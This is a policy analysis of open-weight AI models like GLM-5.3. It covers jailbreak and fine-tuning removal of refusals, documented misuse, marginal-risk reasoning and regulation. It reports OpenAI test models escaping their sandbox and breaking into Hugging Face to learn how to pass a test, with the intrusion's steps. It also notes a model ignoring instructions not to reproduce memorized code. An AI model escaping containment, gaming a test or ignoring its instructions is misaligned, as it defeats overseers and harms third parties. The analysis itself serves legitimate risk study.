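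Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They also removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 of computing. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, and the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Other developers had published their own altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

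The 100% figure comes from the altered model, and nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude in this way because its weights are secret. That part of the comparison reflects the effect of publishing weights more than how carefully Z.ai trained the model. Claude's safeguards have also failed in other ways, for example in 2025, when spies split their attack into small tasks.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells hosted access and wants governments to test models like GLM-5.3, so it gains if open weights look dangerous. Z.ai has the opposite interest but makes similar claims about the model's hacking ability, and CAISI's findings broadly match. The evidence on the safeguards comes mostly from Anthropic, with some support from Irregular, an AI security firm that tested GLM-5.3 in October. According to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters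 report in The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. It completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Its scores on known flaws could therefore overstate its skill, since it may have seen some of the solutions in training. Memorized solutions don't explain the unreported browser flaws that Anthropic's researchers found with it.

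Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report. Its launch statement about added protections is the closest it has come to an answer, but that doesn't cover what happens after someone removes the model's refusals.

### Documented misuse

Misuse of open-weight models is harder to document than misuse of hosted ones. Without a provider's logs, a case usually becomes known only if investigators seize a computer, an attacker leaves files behind or somebody publishes an altered model. A short list of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

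The clearest case is image generation, where Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosted image services can block such requests and report the users, but people running their own copies face no such check. Researchers have also found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, which shows that people want such models and can make them, but not that anyone has used them to commit a crime. A Chinese influence operation that OpenAI described is better evidence of actual use. It ran AI models on its own machines, and OpenAI knew of it only because one participant also used ChatGPT.

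The most serious recent case is much less certain. Breaches at South Korean financial firms came to light on 30 September 2026, and by 14 October the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims included some of the country's largest banks. The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers (South Korea's identity numbers).

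South Korean officials believe that AI agents probably took part in attacks on several banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the country's president as saying that "signs have emerged" of this in at least some of the attacks. The main physical evidence is a server that investigators believe the attackers used. According to *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (The Korea Times, 2026), they found traces on it of ARTEX AI, a Chinese-language open-source program that automatically searches for security weaknesses. The newspaper cautions that this doesn't mean the attacks came from China. A week after the first reports, the attacker was still unidentified, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026).

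The breaches are fairly good evidence that criminals use free AI hacking tools, but weak evidence about open-weight models. Programs like ARTEX normally direct a separate language model, which could be an open-weight model on the attackers' own machines or a hosted one they reached through an API. Traces of the program don't show which kind the attackers used, or how much of the work the model did. The attackers may also have reused passwords from earlier leaks, and regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, so people without AI might have broken into some of these systems too. Finding a model's files on the server would strengthen the case that the attackers used an open-weight model, while matching requests in a provider's logs would point to a hosted one.

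### What it costs to run the largest models

Hardware still keeps some people from misusing the strongest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* objects to Anthropic's warning, arguing that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. Few individuals own machines that could do this, and the same is true of Kimi K3.

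Renting weakens this barrier. At the $24 an hour assumed earlier for a server with eight chips, a month of continuous use costs about $17,000, and eight hours cost $192. If one in eight eight-hour attempts produced a working attack, roughly GLM-5.3's success rate in the Chrome test, each success would cost about $1,500. That would deter someone attacking for fun, but probably not a criminal group that expects to earn much more from a single victim.

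Smaller models need less hardware to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, and Z.ai published it under the MIT licence without the condition for large companies. If its weights take up as little space per parameter as Kimi K3's, they fill about 160 gigabytes, roughly a ninth of K3's size. That is still ten times the memory of an ordinary laptop, but a well-equipped workstation can hold it. Flash was also the model that combined two known flaws for $20.40, so an attacker doesn't need the largest model for every kind of attack.

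## The arguments for and against publishing the weights of powerful models

A criminal group that can rent a server can misuse a strong open-weight model, but this doesn't settle whether the developer should have published it. The group might have managed with an older model or by tricking a hosted one, and many honest people use the same weights. The case for keeping weights private depends on five premises:

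- The model can do serious harm.
- People can remove its safeguards.
- Nobody can undo the publication.
- The model adds to what attackers already have.
- A hosted version would be better controlled.

If one of these is false for a particular model, the case against publishing that model becomes much weaker.

### Whether the model can do serious harm

Most open-weight models are too weak to cause a disaster. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only models close to the frontier in dangerous fields. Staff of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI wrote it with staff of Z.ai, which publishes such models.

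GLM-5.3's test results strongly support the premise for hacking. The evidence is thinner in biology, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Both studies are from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about 2026 models.

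Less powerful models can also cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues found clear harm from sexual images made of real people without their consent, and many image models that can produce them run on a phone. A rule that covered only the most capable models would miss these smaller ones.

The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that people who warn about open weights wrongly assume that anyone who downloads a model can use it as well as its developer can. According to *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a summary of his essay, he thinks attackers also need computing power and the software that directs a model through a task. He adds that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 passed. The need for computing power is a barrier for most individuals, but less of one for a group that can rent a server by the hour. The earlier false alarms concerned much weaker models,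 so they provide little evidence about current ones.

### Removable safeguards and permanent copies

Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, so the second premise is true of at least one leading model. Tse and colleagues add that people can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because further training on harmless data can erode its refusals. They sort possible misusers into four groups, from ordinary users, who rely on tools and altered models that others publish, to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer.

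Filtering the training data is the best answer to this premise, but it is least practical for hacking, where open-weight models have become most capable.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, which gives it a reason to wait. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that its model has an unnoticed ability that would cause $2 billion of damage if the weights were public. Three months of outside testing would have an 80% chance of finding the ability if it exists, and the developer would then keep the weights private. Waiting therefore avoids 5% × 80% × $2 billion, or $80 million, of expected damage. If users would gain $20 million a month from the weights, a three-month delay costs them $60 million, so waiting is worthwhile.

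If testers found nothing in three months, the chance of a hidden danger would be about 1%. Testing for another three months would cost another $60 million and avoid only about $17 million of expected damage, so the developer should publish. On figures like these, the fact that published weights can't be recalled is a good reason to test a model first, but not to withhold it forever.

### Marginal risk

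Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much they increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define it slightly more broadly, as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. "Marginal" here means additional, so a marginal risk can be large.

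Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test. An assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of this misuse already happens, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open-weight models make the problem worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open weights increased the dangers they described, though the dangers may have been real.

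Using this test, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people. Attackers looking for software flaws already had programs that feed software unusual inputs until it breaks, and defenders could use the new models too, with better access to their own systems. Altering a photograph convincingly used to take skill, but a novice can now use an image model that someone else has fine-tuned to depict a particular person.

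Kapoor and colleagues' judgement about software flaws was reasonable in early 2024 but is now out of date, since Anthropic's researchers have used GLM-5.3 to turn unreported browser flaws into a working attack. The group expected such judgements to change as models improved. Most of its members worked at universities and non-profits, though a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which benefit from open models.

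The result also depends on what an assessor compares the new model with. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal to the hacking tools of 2022, less to the already public GLM-5.2, and almost nothing to Claude Mythos Preview, which criminals couldn't get. The most useful comparison for judging a release is therefore with the best tool that the likely attackers can obtain. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

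### How small additions accumulate

Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large increase in danger. Suppose every release makes the total danger 5% greater than it was just before. After ten releases the danger has grown by about 63%, and after 15 it has more than doubled, although no single release raised it by more than 5%.

Comparing each release with a fixed starting point would reveal the cumulative increase sooner. If the companies had agreed to stay within 20% of the original level, they would have stopped before the fourth release, which takes the increase to 21.6%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones, and Bengio and colleagues give the same warning.

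Percentages can also make a large harm look small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a type of fraud costs its victims $1 billion a year, the first 5% increase adds $50 million and the tenth successive one adds $78 million. The paper also warns against counting competitors' expected releases as part of the existing risk, because each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

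*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds to judging each model by the risk it adds. Its author doubts that "everyone else is doing it" is an acceptable excuse for endangering people's lives. The author also thinks companies should agree not to build models with unacceptable risks, and that judging models this way makes such agreements less likely. This is a fair criticism of companies as a group. It is less helpful to a small developer whose competitors won't agree to anything, because withholding its own model may prevent very little harm.

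The 63% figure assumes that defences stay the same. If defenders used each new model to reduce the danger by 3%, ten releases would increase it by about 20%. If they reduced it by 5% each time, the danger would fall slightly. Tse and colleagues include society's ability to withstand attacks in their threshold for this reason, so a model could be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. But published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences, so a developer can't rely on the defences of the best-protected countries.

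### What a ban achieves when attackers can switch

The same reasoning applies to a provider that bans misusers from its hosted model. Suppose 1,000 people try to use the model for attacks and the provider stops 800. Let *m* be the share of those 800 who move to an open-weight model, and *q* how well it serves them compared with the hosted one. The number of attacks that the provider really prevents is:

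800 × (1 − *m* × *q*)

If a provider bans 800 attackers and half of them move to an open model that serves them half as well, the bans are equivalent to stopping 600 attackers. If 90% move and the open model serves them 90% as well, the bans are equivalent to stopping only 152. The same monitoring achieves much less when the open model is a better alternative.

These shares are illustrative, and the formula simplifies by counting an attack made with a half-as-useful model as half an attack. A slightly weaker model may be useless for some crimes and just as good for others. OpenAI has reported that people it bans increasingly use several AI models, so *m* may be high among organised groups.

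A company might decide that stopping 152 attackers doesn't justify the cost of its safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, gives several reasons not to relax them. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people who use a careless model, even if a competitor's model is just as careless. Attackers can also combine two models with different strengths. And if one company lowers its safeguards, others may follow, either suddenly or through small changes that nobody notices.

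Better open-weight models also change the safety case for free access. The earlier comparison between keeping and closing a free service assumed that attackers blocked by the service gave up. In the table below, they can switch to an open-weight model. With a monitored free service, the successful attackers are the 200 the provider misses plus any blocked attackers who then succeed with an open-weight model. Without the service, all 1,000 must find an open-weight model or give up.

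| How well the open model serves attackers | Blocked users who move to it | People who would use it if there were no free service | Attacks with the free service | Attacks without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 400 | 250 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 848 | 810 |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 440 | 450 |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 632 | 810 |

If people blocked by a free service are as likely to turn to an open model as people who never had the service, free access increases misuse, because the 200 whom the provider misses get a better model than they would otherwise have had. The number of extra attacks falls from 150 to 38 as the open model improves. But a refusal may discourage some people who would have looked for an open model without the free service. If only 60% of blocked users turn to an open model, compared with 90% of people who never had the service, free access prevents 10 attacks when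 the open model is poor and 178 when it is good.

Improvements in open-weight models therefore make each ban less useful, but monitored free access may still improve safety. That depends on whether a refusal deters people. It probably deters someone acting on impulse, but probably not an organised group. The table also leaves out what a provider learns from watching failed attempts.

### Whether hosted models are better controlled

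A company that hosts its model can control it, but some companies do so more carefully than others. Zhipu's employees, for example, gave up on copying Anthropic's best model and copied another American company's instead. Tse and colleagues note that some closed providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also override its safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers may also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

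A closed model's weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Thieves could remove the safeguards from the strongest models and, unlike a company, would have no reputation to protect.

A closed model can escape its developer's control even without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it hadn't released. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the models found a flaw in the isolated environment where they were running, escaped from it, and broke into Hugging Face to find out how to pass the test.

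On balance, the argument that hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights still holds for misuse by outsiders, but it is much weaker for accidents inside the company.

### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it. The attackers had uploaded a dataset that ran their commands on one of the company's machines. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

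The security team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

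The programmer Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Hugging Face had an interest in the same conclusion because its business depends on open models, but it was more careful. It wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

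The case supports the claim that open weights help defenders, with some limits. Hosted providers could fix the same problem by approving security teams in advance, as they do for some of their hacking models. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by months but was good enough to read a log, so the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the strongest models. Hugging Face also had the servers and engineers to run the model, which many hospitals and small firms lack.

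### Research, prices and concentrated power

Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, because an API returns only answers. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them. Providers' filters can also block legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people abuse each other online. But some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, also requires the training data.

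Open weights also make models cheaper and easier to adapt, but the total value of this is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies and relied on comparisons with related activity. For example, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, up 98% in a year. That suggests many people want to build with open tools, but some projects may have few or no users.

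One argument for publishing weights is that it spreads the power to decide what a model may do. A closed developer makes that decision alone for everyone who relies on its model. If several companies publish weights, a hospital or a government can set its own rules, and no single company can raise the price it pays or cut off its access. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that heavy reliance on a few models spreads their faults, just as flaws in Intel and ARM processors exposed a vast number of computers in 2018.

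Tse and colleagues point out that when many products use one model, they all share its flaws, and this can happen with popular open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues note that publishing weights also does little to reduce concentration in the chip industry. A market with dozens of open models that all run on Nvidia's chips would still depend heavily on one company.

### Whether restraint only helps Chinese developers

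Supporters of open weights often argue that if American companies withhold theirs, users will choose Chinese models. Developers switch readily, as their move from Llama to Qwen showed. A government that discouraged American companies from publishing would probably speed up this shift.

The argument is weaker as a reason to publish the strongest models. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private, which gave defenders a lead of more than four months before attackers got a similar model. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies similar reasoning to the fear that AI systems might escape human control. If the leading closed models are safe, their lead of roughly six months gives people time to prepare for a dangerous open model.

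American companies can also compete by publishing models about as good as the best Chinese ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This gives users an American option and adds little to what attackers already have. But if companies in both countries keep publishing models slightly better than the other country's latest, these small additions accumulate, as in the example of ten releases.

### The July 2026 letter

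The dispute became a public campaign after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. On 22 July, start-ups in a group called the Little Tech Association wrote to two senior officials to oppose a ban. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* counts more than 200 start-ups, while *Cui Bono*, an AI Central newsletter, counts 179.

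In a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to fund shared data and testing tools. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to treat ordinary distillation differently from unlawful copying.

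Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the letter by 2 August, and *Cui Bono* reports more than 270 within two weeks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. The table sets out the interests of some of the main parties.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
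|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed and led the public campaign | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out servers on which customers run open-weight models |
| Meta | Signed | Earns money from adverts, and free models hurt its rivals |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Hosts open-weight models |
| DoorDash and Coinbase | Signed | Use Chinese models and save money by doing so |
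| Palantir | Signed | Builds custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed within days of the launch | Earn most of their AI revenue from closed models and publish smaller open ones |
| Anthropic | Did not sign, but opposes a ban | Sells hosted access and publishes no weights |

OpenAI signed the letter even though a ban on Chinese models would probably have sent it some customers. The letter doesn't oblige signatories to publish anything. Before OpenAI signed, 杨 noted in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发：英伟达等逾20家科技公司联署公开信支持开放权重AI模型* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. By signing, it avoided the criticism that fell on Anthropic and gave up very little. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI.

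Other signatories had more to lose. Michele Catasta, president of the programming service Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Replit builds products on other developers' models, so it benefits from having more of them to choose from. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and the company also knows from direct experience what it would lose under a ban.

### Anthropic's reply

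Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading American developer that declined to sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter's points about access, competition and customers' control.

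Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He argued that banning open weights wouldn't prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only an army could use. His other fear is that criminals or terrorists will misuse a powerful model. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. By the formula for bans, such a rule would stop almost none of the 1,000 attackers but would burden firms like Airbnb.

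He asked for three other measures: tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence such as a vaccine takes years. This is a good reason to judge hacking and biology separately, since software companies can often fix a flaw within days, although many users take much longer to install the fix.

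*Cui Bono* points out that Amodei's proposals match Anthropic's commercial position. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and mandatory tests would add less to its costs than to those of a developer with no testing team, because Anthropic already tests its own models. But a ban would probably have brought Anthropic customers, so Amodei's opposition to one is some evidence that he is sincere. In August he called regulating AI or spreading it widely through open models a false choice, according to Fortune (2026).

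Even if every model is tested, it is still unclear how strict the tests should be for open ones. In their guidelines, Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for open-weight models than for hosted ones, measured by the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. This fits Amodei's proposal if regulators use the same tests for all models but require open ones to stay further below the danger level. Z.ai helped write the guidelines, which makes the recommendation more persuasive because a stricter limit would restrict its own releases. But the guidelines are voluntary, and they present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as a good example.

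### Where researchers disagree

Few of the researchers cited here want to ban open weights or to publish the weights of every model. Casper and colleagues, who have studied the technical weaknesses of open-weight models, expect a good future to include both open and closed models. They also think it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. Tse and colleagues leave the loss of human control over AI out of their guidelines because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely.

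*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for publication even though its author expects this to cause some deaths from chemical or biological attacks. The author estimates a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover, and thinks open models reduce that risk by helping safety researchers and showing the public what AI can do. The author admits that the conclusion depends on difficult estimates.

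The argument for publication depends heavily on the 30% figure. If publication reduced the chance of a takeover by one-3,000th of its starting value, and a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, publication would save 800,000 lives on average if the chance started at 30%, but about 27,000 if it started at 1%. Someone who expected publication to lead to 100,000 deaths from attacks would favour it in the first case and oppose it in the second. Open models could also speed up AI development outside the big companies, which the author thinks is probably harmful.

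Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, favor opening models in stages as developers show that the models are safe. They point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Meta, for example, released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety rules. Staged release works only if the developers of the strongest open models follow similar rules, and in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard.

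## Which rules apply to open-weight models and whom they can reach

To limit the dangers of open-weight models, a government can regulate four parties: the developer, the host, the company that builds a model into a product, and the user. The developer can do the most, because it can test the model and decide whether to publish the weights. But most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where European and American regulators have little power. Hosts and companies that build products are easier to reach, though they control only their own copies.

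### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The Act also covers free models. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, uploading a model to a public site places it on the European market even if the developer charges nothing.

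A developer who publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both documentation duties and does not have to appoint a representative. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines that open models help research, and that publishing the weights, the model's structure and instructions for use already makes a model fairly transparent. The developer must still meet the duties on copyright and the training summary, because weights reveal little about the training data.

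A developer can lose the exemption by charging for the model. The Commission counts a licence as paid if it is free for universities but not for businesses, or free only up to a certain scale. It also refuses the exemption if people can reach the model only through the developer's own site and that site charges or carries adverts, so a free chatbot like ChatGPT would not qualify. A developer also loses the exemption by requiring personal data, unless it uses the data only for security. Optional paid services are allowed, so DeepSeek can sell access to R1 on its own servers as long as anyone can download the weights.

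The table applies the Commission's examples to four licences described earlier, assuming that none of the models poses systemic risk.

| Model | Licence condition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | None beyond the MIT licence | Keeps the exemption |
| Llama | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Loses it, because the condition depends on the number of users |
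| Kimi K2 | Very successful products must display the model's name | Unclear, because developers may ask for credit but this duty depends on scale |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies with over $10 billion in revenue that sell access must pass a security review | Probably loses it, because proportionate safety terms are allowed but this one depends on the customer's size |

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

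Losing the exemption mostly means more paperwork. Suppose the documents and the representative cost a developer $1 million a year. At the licence fee used earlier, $0.60 per million tokens, 1.7 trillion tokens would cover that, which is less than 4% of one week's traffic on OpenRouter in June. The rule is therefore unlikely to stop developers from charging large customers. A Chinese developer must have a representative in Europe if it charges for its model but not if it gives the model away, so regulators may have nobody in Europe to contact about the models that spread most freely.

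### Models with systemic risk

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this group by default if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and the Commission can add others that are as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the group.

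Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission justifies exempting open models from other duties on the grounds that they are transparent, but transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe.

Publishing the weights makes some of these duties less useful. A developer can still test an open-weight model before release as thoroughly as a closed one. But the duty to protect the weights from theft has no purpose once the developer has published them, and the developer can report only incidents that it sees on its own service or hears about from others. Regulators, however, can download an open-weight model and test it themselves without the developer's help.

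### EU enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

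The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release.

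The other set covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received it. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that about 20 did, and that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions. She confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The requests therefore reach developers abroad, though making a foreign company answer is much harder than sending a request.

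In late November the Commission was still gathering information, including about safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to go further if necessary, by testing models, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than four for each of the ten or so companies with the most advanced models.

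Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Three per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is about $3 million, so its maximum would be €15 million, a small part of its research spending. A Chinese company with no offices or money in Europe might not pay. Shutting it out of the European market would be a stronger threat, because its hosted service would lose its customers there. But Europeans who had already downloaded its models could keep using them.

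### American laws on developers

Congress hasn't passed a general safety law for the most capable models, but some states have. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the act, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer who publishes weights must publish the same basic report as one who offers the model through an API.

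The stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. That limit exempts start-ups, but also some of the main open-weight developers. Z.ai had revenue of a little over $100 million in 2025, and MiniMax had less than $117 million. Both are growing quickly and may soon exceed the limit, but California would still have to enforce its law against companies in China. New York modelled its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, largely on California's.

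The main federal bill under discussion is the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of these changes deals specifically with published weights. The bill will lapse if the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, doesn't pass it. Trahan would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

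Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the next Congress to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. This power would work on a hosted model at any time but on an open-weight model only before publication, so the government would need notice of each open-weight release and enough time to test the model first.

### China's rules for its own developers

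China's government has more power over DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai than any other government does, but it hasn't settled on one policy. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry linked the sharing of open-source models to systems for legal compliance. China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

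According to Tse and colleagues, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 also recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, clear lists of prohibited uses and each party's security duties. This could help honest companies. For example, a hospital that adapts Qwen would know which dangers Alibaba had found and who should fix them. But a list of prohibited uses can't stop someone who intends to break it, and the developer can't see who misuses the model.

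The limits on overseas access that Chinese officials discussed in 2026 would be far stronger. If Beijing told developers not to publish their best models, the main supply of strong open-weight models would stop, whatever Europe or the United States did. Its reported motives concern China's own security and technology, so its limits might not address other countries' worries about misuse. It might also impose no limits. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is meant to spread Chinese AI abroad, and strict export limits would work against that goal.

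### Hosts

A host such as Amazon or Together AI holds its customers' accounts and text. A government could therefore require it to screen requests, keep records, report serious misuse and close accounts, even when the model's developer is in China.

Screening need not make hosting much more expensive. Anthropic's redesigned classifier increases computing by about 1%, which would add little more than a cent to the $1.33 of computing per million tokens in the earlier example. A small host would also have to obtain a good classifier and pay people to review what it flags, which would cost more than the extra computing. Some customers would leave, because they use open-weight models to keep their text private.

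The customers most likely to leave are the ones the rule is meant to catch. A criminal banned by an American host can find a host in another country that offers the same model, or rent a server and run the model there. A government could also require hardware rental companies to check who their customers are. These companies know who pays for a server with eight chips but usually not what runs on it, so the check would be more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

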